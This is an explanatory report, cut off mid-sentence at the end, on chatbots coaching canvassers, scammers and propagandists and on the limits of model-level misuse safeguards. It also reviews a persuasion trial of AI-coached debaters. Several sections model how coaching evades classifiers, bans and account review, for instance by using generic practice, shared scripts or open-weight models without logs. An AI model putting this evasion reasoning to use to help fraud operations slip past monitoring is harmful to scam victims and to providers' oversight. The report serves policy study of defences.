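# People trained by AI and the limits of misuse safeguards built into models

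## What it means for a model to train a person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can train people for work that consists of talking to people. The usual method is role-play, in which the model plays a voter, customer or patient, the learner practises on it, and the model comments on the attempt. Political campaigners, trade unions and universities already offer such tools. A person could prepare for fraud or covert propaganda in the same way and then act without using AI, which is a problem for safeguards that work only on a model's own conversations.

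Campaign Lab, a London group that builds election tools for progressive campaigners, offers a practice tool called Canvas Coach. LabourList's *A guide to ‘winning in May’* (2026) describes a session in which the user reads a short description of a voter (the reporter's was a 37-year-old named Michael Davis) and then practises a doorstep conversation with the chatbot playing that voter. The tool then gives a score out of ten and tips for doing better with that voter. Other tools work by voice. Civic Tech Guide's *canvasstraining.org* reviews an American app in which the learner speaks into a microphone. When the reviewer stalled over a question about drug prices, the virtual resident replied with polite impatience.

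Suppose a new volunteer spends an evening practicing with such a tool. The volunteer opens with a speech on national policy, which goes badly. The tool suggests asking about the street first, and the volunteer tries again. The next day, the volunteer knocks on strangers' doors without any device. This is coaching, in which a model teaches, rehearses or corrects a person before that person acts.

If the same volunteer had skipped the practice, worn an earpiece, and repeated lines that a model suggested while the voter was talking, that would have been live assistance. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a written form of it used by fraud networks that the company had banned. The fraudsters often pasted in messages that seemed to come from their targets and asked OpenAI's model to continue the conversation as a fake persona.

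The campaign could instead have let a chatbot talk to the voter, which is automation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) gives the example of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose team used AI chatbots to text voters before the November election. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that such bots can hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once.

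The cases differ in what happens when the model is taken away. The automated campaign stops, the volunteer with the earpiece is a novice again, and the coached volunteer carries on. Only coaching is meant to produce a trained operative, someone who can carry on without the model. *Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles*, a paper on training workers to lift safely, makes a similar distinction between a learning device and an assisting device, such as a lumbar belt or an exoskeleton. By its standard, feedback has taught something only if the improvement persists after the feedback stops.

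Real use doesn't always fit these definitions neatly. A fraud worker might rehearse with a model in the morning and paste messages into it all afternoon, and someone who relies on live assistance for months may pick up some skill. When a model drafts a script, it automates the writing, and the person who reads the script aloud learns little unless they also practise it.

### Canvassers, scammers, recruiters and propagandists

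This report covers four kinds of operative. A canvasser talks to voters at the door or by phone to find out whom they support, persuade them or get them to vote. A scammer deceives people into handing over money or valuable information. OpenAI divides that work into "the ping" (cold contact), "the zing" (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and "the sting" (taking the money or information). A recruiter persuades people to join or work for an organisation, such as a trade union, a company or an extremist movement. A propagandist tries to change public opinion, often while hiding who is behind the message.

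These jobs all involve getting a stranger's attention, earning some trust and answering objections, so a tool for one can serve another with modest changes. Campaign Lab's *Rep Coach* describes how volunteers built a doorknocking bot for first-time canvassers, which Campaign Lab then reworked with the digital arm of Britain's Trades Union Congress into a trainer for union representatives. The trainer's practice conversations include recruiting members, and Campaign Lab compares it to a flight simulator.

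Both versions have lawful uses. Canvassing is usually lawful, and parties openly train people for it. The Labour Party's *Doorstep Campaigning Resources*, for example, include recorded webinars and an online course on how to knock on doors. Outside politics, *AI-Powered Training Tools for Practicing Conversations*, from the University of California, San Francisco, directs users to a simulator in which an AI plays both the difficult colleague and the coach. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of community health workers in rural India, proposes a one- to two-week programme in which the workers phone an AI each day, practise a five-minute conversation with a simulated patient and get immediate feedback. The study recommends presenting the system only as a practice environment. It also recommends that the feedback describe the conversation without judging it, because a model cannot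 determine what the household is like or whether the woman in it is safe.

Coaching is misuse only when its purpose is harmful, and the purpose may never appear in the conversation. A nurse, a canvasser and a fraudster could all ask a model to play a wary stranger and then explain where they lost the stranger's trust. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that it reads the same whether its purpose is lawful or harmful.

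### The layers of safeguards

AI companies combine safeguards against misuse in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions the usual image for it, slices of Swiss cheese in which one slice covers the holes in another. The layers observe different things, and for coaching this difference matters more than the number of layers.

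A usage policy is a provider's written rules on what its models may be used for. It defines what counts as a violation but does not detect violations itself. The provider's staff apply the definition when they train models, build filters and review accounts. Some policies go into detail about particular trades. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, for example, lists permitted and prohibited campaign work.

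Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model itself. Developers reward the model for declining certain requests, and afterwards it declines similar ones without anyone stepping in. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a model that learns to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. The model receives only the conversation and any instructions from the business that built the app, so it has no information about the user's employer or plans unless the user types it in.

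Classifiers are separate programs that flag or block certain inputs or outputs. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and the company can run several at once while the main conversation continues. Each reads much the same text as the main model but checks it for only one type of violation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. Because Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), they must use little compute and rarely interfere with innocent users.

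Those two layers are model-level safeguards, which act on what users ask a model or on what it produces. In account monitoring, the provider reviews a user's activity across sessions and may warn or ban the user. Anthropic does this partly by summarising each interaction and then analysing the summaries together, to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. It applies this method to possible cyberattacks and to models that operate a computer. Investigators also compare account activity with outside reports of abuse. Many people use a model through another firm's app, and Anthropic lets those firms decide whether to pass on an identifier for each user. Without one, Anthropic has more trouble tracing a violation to a person.

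Controls outside the AI company can detect the act itself or its traces. A messaging service can watch for mass invitations, a bank can watch for odd transfers, and a voter or police officer may notice what a caller is doing. In one of the 2025 scam cases, WhatsApp banned the fraudsters' fake investment groups. OpenAI and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, have also exchanged information on such networks. The 2026 edition of the safety report, as summarised by the law firm Hogan Lovells, places such measures under "building societal resilience". They can work even if the offender never used AI. In the example of the volunteer, they are the only controls that could detect anything on the doorstep, but they don't cover the evening's practice.

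All this describes a model that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where its maker has no traffic to classify or accounts to monitor.

### Uplift, transfer and retention

Whether coaching by AI deserves concern depends partly on its uplift, meaning how much better a person does with AI than with the other help available, such as the internet, books or human trainers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects other definitions of uplift, which contradict each other: the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, Britain's AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological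 laboratory* (2025) calls the concept "not well defined" and therefore hard to measure.

The uplift from a chatbot is whatever it adds beyond the preparation people could get without it. An evening with Canvas Coach might look impressive compared with no preparation, but campaigns already have other ways to train volunteers. The campaign handbook *How to Run for Office* tells organisers to have volunteers role-play in pairs for thirty minutes before a first shift. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that volunteers for "deep canvassing", a style built on listening and personal stories, had about five hours of training and practice before three hours of work. Safety tests in chemistry and biology make the same kind of comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that the group without AI often keeps basic internet access.

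Transfer is skill gained with a model that shows up in a different setting where the model is absent. If the volunteer's score on the app rises from five to eight, the volunteer has become better at the app, but real voters may respond to other things. Psychologists grade transfer as near or far by how much the new situation differs from the practice, and *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer* lists time passed, test format and field of knowledge as the dimensions on which it can differ.

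Retention is how much of a gained skill remains after a delay. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* explains that teachers of physical skills do not trust a test given straight after practice because it may measure a temporary state. A retention test comes after a rest, usually of a few hours or days, so that temporary effects can fade. Some studies of AI test people without this delay. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants answered follow-up questions without the assistant immediately after the main task, and the paper deliberately refers to gains that "carry over" rather than to learning.

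### How a randomised trial measures them

People who choose to practise with an AI may be keener or more talented than people who do not, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. In a randomised trial, researchers instead assign recruits by chance to AI coaching or another kind of preparation. With enough recruits, the groups should differ, on average, only in their preparation.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out what a fair later test requires. The paper concerns people who check facts with AI, but the design suits canvassers equally well. The test must exclude the AI, use new material and follow a delay. The quantity of interest is then, in simplified form,

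effect = average of [Y(c) − Y(k)]

where Y(c) is the score a person would get on the later test after coaching, and Y(k) is the score the same person would get after the comparison activity. Nobody can go through both, so the average of each randomly assigned group stands in for one of the terms. Trattner wants two comparison groups, one that practises without AI and one that does not practise further. Coaching could beat idleness and still lose to ordinary practice, and in that case the coached group need not have lost any skill. A separate measure compares performance with and without the tool at a single moment after practice. That measure captures the value of live assistance, and it cannot reveal what the person has learned.

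Persuasion can be scored as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in a persuader's group minus the average in the control group, in percentage points (pp). If the averages were 58 and 53, the effect would be 5 pp.

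A trial of coaching has to randomise the persuaders as well as the listeners, which limits what the data can show. If twenty volunteers speak to a thousand voters, the trial has still tested the coaching on only twenty people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an analysis that ignores such groupings overstates its precision. It also lists other hazards. Members of the comparison group may use a chatbot at home, which shrinks the measured difference. The AI group may get extra instruction along with the AI, which inflates the difference. A study that ends after a two-hour session provides no information about the following month.

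Even a well-run trial yields only an estimate, which researchers usually report with a 95% confidence interval. In an invented example, voters who met AI-coached volunteers ended 3 percentage points higher than voters who met volunteers with ordinary training, with an interval from −1 to 7. Roughly, this means that effects between a loss of 1 point and a gain of 7 fit the data reasonably well, provided that the calculation's assumptions hold. A narrow interval means a precise estimate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes a long run of such intervals, about 95 in 100 of which would contain the true effect, and not the probability that this particular interval does.

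Because the invented interval includes zero, coaching may have made no difference. Reporting that it had no effect would be a mistake, since a gain of 7 points fits the data as well as a loss of 1. For such cases, Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017), a group that reviews medical trials, recommends saying that the treatment may help, but the interval indicates that it might make little or no difference. To claim that two kinds of training work equally well, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter in practice.

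## Why training might escape safeguards built into a model

Refusals and classifiers can intervene while a fraudster practises with a chatbot, but not in the calls that the fraudster later makes without it. This gap is dangerous only if four conditions all hold:

1. The model gives the coaching, despite its refusal training and any classifiers.
2. The skill transfers to real conversations and lasts long enough to matter.
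3. The coaching beats the other training on offer, such as manuals, colleagues and human trainers.
4. A trained person is worth having when an AI could hold the conversation itself.

The threat depends on all of these conditions holding. If people lose the skill within days, for example, it hardly matters how freely the model taught it. Trials of AI practice and AI help have had mixed results on whether skill transfers. Whether the conditions hold also depends on the kind of work, since a chatbot can replace someone who sends text messages more easily than someone who knocks on doors.

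### Harm that depends on context

Whether a model gives the coaching depends partly on what it can infer about the user's purpose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model usually has too little information to judge that purpose. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The malicious part is in the file, which the model never receives. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, and marketers would lose a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where attackers use a model's output, with tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

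Misuse is harder to detect when a model coaches a person than when it writes the harmful text itself. If a model writes a phishing email, a scanner can check the model's words when they reach the victim. A person the model has coached can write the email themselves, so none of the model's text needs to reach the victim.

The essay allows some exceptions. For example, a model can refuse to produce child sexual abuse material without knowing the context, because that material is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), goes further, arguing that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A law teacher commenting on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, pointed out that people can misuse planes and medicines too, yet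 societies still regulate how safe those products are in ordinary use.

Supporters of model-level safeguards accept part of the argument. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) grants that whether a model's action is harmful "may depend almost entirely on context" that developers lack while building the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines safeguards on models with "societal readiness" measures, which strengthen defences outside the model. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how much each kind of protection can contribute.

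A developer could try to close the gap by giving the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* because it would break the security rule that a system should have no more access than its task requires, and would create new ways to steal personal data. They grant that refusals hinder casual offenders.

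### An invented example with fifty recruits

Suppose a fraudulent investment firm hires fifty recruits. Each does ten one-hour practice sessions with a commercial chatbot, so the provider logs 500 sessions. Each recruit then holds 20 conversations a day for 200 days without AI. Together they hold 200,000 conversations, and the provider logs none of them.

Suppose also that the provider's classifier has a 0.1% chance of flagging any one session, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag in n sessions is one minus the chance that all n pass:

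1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The chance of at least one flag in 500 sessions is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, so the whole course is more likely than not to pass without one. If the recruits instead used live assistance in all 200,000 conversations, the provider could expect about 200 flags and would almost certainly see at least one. At the firm's rate of 1,000 conversations a day, the first flag would come after about a day on average.

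However, the sessions are unlikely to be independent, because the recruits share a script and probably word things alike. A classifier that misses one session will therefore tend to miss the others. In the extreme case, it flags all of the firm's sessions or none, and the chance of any flag is only 0.1%. In a milder case, a classifier recognises the style of one firm in ten and flags 1% of that firm's sessions. The average rate is still 0.1%, but the results differ greatly from the independent case because the other nine firms are never flagged, however many sessions they run.

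| How the classifier flags | At least one flag in 500 practice sessions | At least one flag in 200,000 conversations with live assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 0.01% each | 5% | Almost 100% |
| Independently, 0.1% each | 39% | Almost 100% |
| Independently, 1% each | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% each for one firm in ten, otherwise never | 9.9% | 10% |
| All or none, 0.1% chance of all | 0.1% | 0.1% |

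Similarity between sessions can lower the 39% figure for practice a lot, but with the average fixed at 0.1%, no pattern of dependence can raise it above 50% (500 times 0.1%). The near-certainty of catching live assistance also disappears. In the one-firm-in-ten case, practice and live assistance are almost equally likely to trigger a flag, and the advantage of practice comes from what happens afterwards.

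### What a ban leaves behind

A ban immediately ends live assistance, at least until the user finds another account or model, but it doesn't remove a skill that someone has already learned. Suppose all fifty recruits train in parallel and the provider bans the whole firm at the first flag. Under the original assumptions, if a flag comes during training, it comes, on average, just before the halfway point, when each recruit has done four or five sessions. The recruits keep what they learned in those sessions and miss the rest of the course. If they relied on live assistance instead, the same ban after one day would leave them without AI help for the remaining 199 days.

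Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, account for bans in a way that fits this asymmetry, although their subject is large-scale harm by novices. A safety case is a structured argument that a risk stays below some level. In theirs, testers try to get harmful help from a protected model, and each ban adds to the time that the attempt takes. In simplified notation,

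p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the model has fulfilled, Q is the number of requests a user would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time safeguards add. The two p terms give the chance of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. With safeguards, a user therefore takes longer to reach the same chance of success. Nothing in the equation lowers a chance the user has already reached.

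Delay can still prevent harm because some offenders give up, and Clymer and colleagues' model includes how much time offenders are willing to spend. But few are likely to give up over a course that takes only ten hours. Clymer and colleagues warn that their kind of argument is difficult to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. They also give the developer a month to respond once the estimated risk becomes too high, but recruits who practise for an hour each working day would finish the course in two weeks.

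### Logs and stated intentions

When an AI model trains someone, the conversations leave logs that the provider can examine together. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into a model. A person reviewing an account may have hundreds of queries to examine and, if an attack has occurred, can use it as evidence of intent.

Suppose a review of each recruit's full ten-session history in the invented firm has an independent 5% chance of exposing that recruit. The chance of exposing at least one of the fifty is then 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This is far better than 39%, but the review can't happen until the training is over because it needs the full history. On average it would expose two or three recruits, and the others would continue unless the provider connected their accounts.

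An attack also provides less evidence of a model's involvement when the model only coached the attacker. When a scammer pastes a model's reply into a chat with a victim, investigators can look for the same words in the provider's logs. They can't match a coached scammer's phone call to the logs this way, though police who seize the scammer's device may find the practice sessions on it. If the firm ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the provider has no logs to search. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, puts open-weight models only months behind the most capable closed ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that small teams can cheaply remove some safeguards from open-weight models.

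Practice sessions may also reveal intent more than single requests do. Someone who rehearses has to describe the situation and supply their own attempts at handling it, while someone who asks for a polite email discloses almost nothing. Some evidence suggests that models can use such clues. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study for Britain's AI Security Institute, tested fourteen models with series of twelve requests. One model refused a request because the progression of the conversation "strongly indicates malicious intent". On another run, the same model answered the same request with technical details and a note about its dual uses.

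The models in that study also helped less when the requests stated a harmful purpose. The drop was smaller for romance scams and the impersonation of chief executives than for identity theft, where the requests were more technical. Mai and colleagues explain that the boundary between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear in social manipulation.

A practice session reveals more about its purpose when it is specific. Practice at winning a stranger's trust is dual-use, but practice at persuading a pensioner to move savings to a fake trading site is not. Generic practice gives a classifier little to detect, but it also gives a scam recruit little that a lawful canvassing app wouldn't.

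### Manuals, scripts and human trainers

Fraudsters and campaigners trained people long before chatbots existed. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of existing technologies. When a model coaches people, that added risk depends on uplift, which is how much more they can do with the model's help than with existing resources.

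The uplift may be very small for large fraud operations. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams, in which workers build trust by text over weeks or months before steering victims towards fake investments. The compounds running these scams already had formal training, playbooks and scripts, and could quickly put novices to work. One trafficking survivor recalled copying and pasting scripted dialogue, but also receiving extensive training in how to give a target "emotional value".

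Mai and colleagues found that models added little to the information a fraudster could get elsewhere. In 67.5% of cases, the model refused or gave nothing beyond what experts thought a basic web search would provide. Only 5.6% of responses contained ready-to-use material or better, although the figure was 22.5% for two open-weight models modified to remove their safeguards. These results are weaker evidence than they look because nobody ran the web searches for comparison and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

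The study also measured information rather than practice. A manual can list a stranger's likely objections, but it cannot raise them at an awkward moment or comment on the reply. A human partner can do both, but the invented firm would need 500 hours of a partner's time, or about three months of full-time work for one trainer. Recruits could instead play the stranger for each other, as campaign handbooks advise, and the model would then offer only better acting and better feedback. Uplift is probably largest for a lone offender or a small group with no experienced colleague to learn from.

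Low uplift alone doesn't determine what a provider should do. Another commenter on AI Snake Oil argued that new products shouldn't be as unsafe as the internet just because risky information is already available there, and that companies have good reasons of their own to avoid contributing to harm.

### Fading skills and departing staff

Skills fade without use, so cutting off further training might eventually achieve what a ban does to live assistance at once. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using. The paper fits the loss after time t with the curve

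loss = A(1 − e^(−mt))

where A is the total loss that the curve approaches and m sets the speed. Half of that eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. But the curve describes disuse, and recruits who hold twenty conversations a day are using the skill constantly. They might even improve, although unsupervised work can also entrench bad habits.

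Long breaks need not erase a skill either, though the surgical evidence for this is at best a rough guide to persuasion. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that participants kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 60% of their gain in rated quality after a year. Results elsewhere in medicine are less consistent. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* cites one review that found no complete loss of skills between four months and two years after training, and another that reported that trainee surgeons had completely lost simulated shoulder-surgery skills after six months without using them.

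Staff turnover is a bigger problem for the invented firm. If all fifty recruits leave every 50 days, the firm has to train four groups in 200 days, which raises the number of practice sessions from 500 to 2,000. If each session independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag rises from 39% to 86%. However, experienced recruits could teach the newcomers themselves, and the provider would then have no further sessions to log.

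### People or automation

As AI gets better at holding conversations, there is less reason to train people to hold them. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants text for a week with a person and an AI agent, both of which they believed were human. The human partners had six hours of training in tactics from real scams. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the humans with 18%. The trial was small, and because its human partners lacked the months of experience that real scammers have, it is better evidence that AI can outperform briefly trained novices than that it can outperform experts.

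The insiders nevertheless described reasons to keep using human workers. Trafficked labour still cost less than commercial AI access, and syndicates left the final stage, taking the victim's money, to senior staff who could improvise when a victim resisted. Gressel and colleagues had no reports of a fully automated scam, but they expect falling prices to bring more automation.

Some work, such as canvassing and much recruitment, has to be done in person. A trained operative can also keep working after a provider bans the organisation's accounts. This independence becomes more useful as providers get better at stopping automation and live assistance, so stronger safeguards could make coaching more attractive.

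## Expert debaters coached by the AI that had beaten them

Hackenburg and colleagues have run the most direct test so far of whether an AI can coach people to persuade. Elite debaters who had done worse than an AI at changing strangers' minds spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around it, then tried again without its help. Their messages became longer and more factual. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the AI was still more persuasive.

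The trial was the second of four experiments, which together cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting data. They released the results in June 2026 and revised the paper in November, after a survey of how long the effects had lasted.

### The contest before the coaching

The first three experiments measured how much a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, shifted people's agreement with a British policy position, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Nobody could paste text into the chat, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply.

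The researchers tried to give the debaters a good chance. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to use, choosing ones they expected to argue well, and the researchers paid each of them for about eight hours of research. The best four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Every debater also earned a bonus for each conversation, and the bonus was larger the more effective they were compared with the AI.

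The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by providing information. That strategy came from an earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information were the most convincing in that study, but that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

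To estimate each group's effect, the researchers fitted a model that, in simplified form, is

final rating = a + b × first rating + issue + earlier conversations + group + persuader + participant + error

The group term is each group's persuasive effect, compared with people who had a neutral chat. The persuader term accounts for differences in skill within a group, which matters because each persuader held many conversations. The 43 coached debaters, for example, held 1,081 in total.

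| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters, before coaching | 56 | 8 hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

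The AI's effect was about 12.9 percentage points, so its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over random members of the public. Of the participants who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

In older evidence, AI and expert debaters were more evenly matched. In *This House Debates AI*, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Raters picked a winner and scored the quality of the debating, so a debater could win without changing anyone's mind.

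In the tournament, the researchers picked roughly the most persuasive tenth of 1,154 ordinary people. Those who took part in the main experiment moved participants 2.5 percentage points further than random laypeople did. Better pay and more practice may explain some of that difference. Even so, an organisation that can try out many recruits and keep the best might gain more from selection than these debaters gained from coaching.

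### Eight hours with the coaching tool

Forty-three of the 56 debaters returned for the second experiment. They used the tool in two four-hour sessions, which the researchers monitored through a group chat. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, with about five practice conversations each, and could read the instructions the researchers had given it. They could also reread their own conversations from the first experiment and see, for the first time, how far each one had shifted the other person's view.

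The tool's last feature let debaters ask what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. A debater who had lost a participant's interest halfway through an argument about pensions, for example, could go back to that message and compare the AI's answer with their own.

The debaters then had new conversations on the same issues, with the same incentives but no AI advice, which tested whether they could apply the coaching on their own.

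The debaters' writing became more like the AI's. Their messages were about 10 words, or 19%, longer than their earlier ones. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation rose by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3.0 to 4.6. Both changes were statistically significant.

The change in persuasion was not statistically significant. The estimated gain was 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +2.5. Coaching may have had no effect, or it may have added 2.5 points, which would be more than a quarter of the debaters' original effect. Even that gain would have left them well behind the AI.

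The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error was about 0.77 pp. A true gain of 1 pp would therefore reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The true gain would have to be slightly more than 2 pp to have an 80% chance of being detected. The experiment is good evidence against a large improvement but only weak evidence against a modest one.

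Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's. The highest was a coached debater's, at 9.9 percentage points, which was 4.0 points below the AI's.

### Three estimates of the AI's lead

The paper gives two figures for the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching, because it uses two statistical models.

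| Stage | How the model estimates the AI's effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before coaching | One average over the first three experiments | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Before coaching | The first experiment separately | 6.0 pp (4.6 to 7.4) |
| After coaching | The second experiment separately | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |

The 4.6 pp figure comes from a model that compares every group of persuaders with a single AI average. The 6.0 and 4.1 figures come from a model of the first two experiments alone, which estimates the AI's result separately in each. The change around the coaching is the difference between 6.0 and 4.1. Comparing 4.6 with 4.1 mixes the two models and makes the change look much too small.

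The lead fell by 1.9 pp, although the debaters improved by only 1.0 pp. Writing D for the debaters' effect, A for the AI's, and 1 and 2 for the experiments, the reduction is

(A₁ − D₁) − (A₂ − D₂) = (D₂ − D₁) + (A₁ − A₂)

or 1.9 = 1.0 + 0.9. Nearly half of the narrowing came from a lower score for the AI in the second experiment.

That drop may have occurred because the second experiment's participants were harder to persuade. In that case, the debaters improved despite a harder audience, and 1.9 pp may be the fairer measure of their progress. If the AI itself performed worse the second time, 1.0 pp is fairer. The 0.9 pp difference could also be due to chance.

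The coached debaters' effect was 9.7 pp, the largest for any human group. The direct estimate of the gain is 1.0 pp. Subtracting the 8.3 pp in the first table from 9.7 gives a misleading 1.4 pp, because those two totals also come from different models.

### Whether the coaching caused the gain

The second experiment had no group of debaters who returned without coaching. Trattner's design for testing transfer would have added debaters who spent the eight hours practising without AI, and others who did no further practice. Without these comparison groups, the 1.0 pp combines any benefit of the tool with the effects of everything else that had happened since the debaters' first attempt.

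The estimate probably overstates the effect of the coaching, because the debaters had other advantages that would have helped them anyway. Each had already held about 20 conversations in the first experiment, on the same issues and in the same chat window. Their paid preparation had doubled to about 16 hours in total, and they had had weeks to think about what went wrong.

Some of the tool's help didn't depend on a model. The scores on the old transcripts came from the participants' own ratings, and a debater could have learned from them on paper. A campaign or fraud operation that records its results could give its staff similar feedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of those scores from the effects of practising with the AI or reading its suggested replies.

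Another problem is that the debaters who returned may have been keener, or better persuaders to begin with, than the 13 who stayed away. The comparisons of message length and claims avoid this problem because they use the same people before and after coaching. For persuasion, the statistical model's persuader term should account for some of the differences between people, but it can't be used to estimate how the missing debaters would have responded to coaching.

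The debaters, on the other hand, had competed for an average of 8.9 years, so eight more hours could hardly change them much. Random laypeople started 3.6 percentage points lower and had more to learn. Coaching may do more for beginners. For example, in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants with an AI coach became more likely to acknowledge other people's feelings. New recruits to a gang or campaign are more like those participants than like world-champion debaters, so the debaters' result is a poor guide to what recruits would gain.

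The debaters also faced the same issues again, so any improvement may have come from learning better facts about the monarchy and pensions rather than a way of arguing that works on any subject. Knowledge of specific issues would be enough for a canvasser defending one set of policies, but a propagandist who moves from topic to topic would need the broader skill.

### Speed, length and checkable claims

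The second experiment also tested handicapping the AI. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a constrained AI, which had to write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them.

The models didn't keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers corrected this by setting a new target each day:

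next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words at the halfway point and the goal was 51, the next target would be 42, so that the full sample would average 51.

Under these limits, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 percentage points. Participants stayed for about as many turns with either version, so the unconstrained AI didn't win by keeping people in the conversation longer.

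The participants' ratings suggest that the limits mainly removed information. Ratings for the strength of the arguments and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much, and participants found the constrained AI more human.

Counts of checkable claims support the same account. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, those that made more claims persuaded more. In a linear fit, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups (R² = 0.89). Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims in each conversation, the remaining difference between humans and AI was about 1 percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

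The fit of 0.89 is less conclusive than it sounds because it relates group averages, which hide most of the variation between conversations, and only four of the groups were human. Debaters and random laypeople also differ in many ways besides how many facts they mention. The constrained AI provides experimental evidence, but the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages at the same time, so it's unclear whether speed or length mattered more.

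The fitted line uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion. A rough version of the line runs from the uncoached debaters, at about 3.0 claims and 8.7 pp, to the full-speed AI, at about 37 claims and 13.9 pp:

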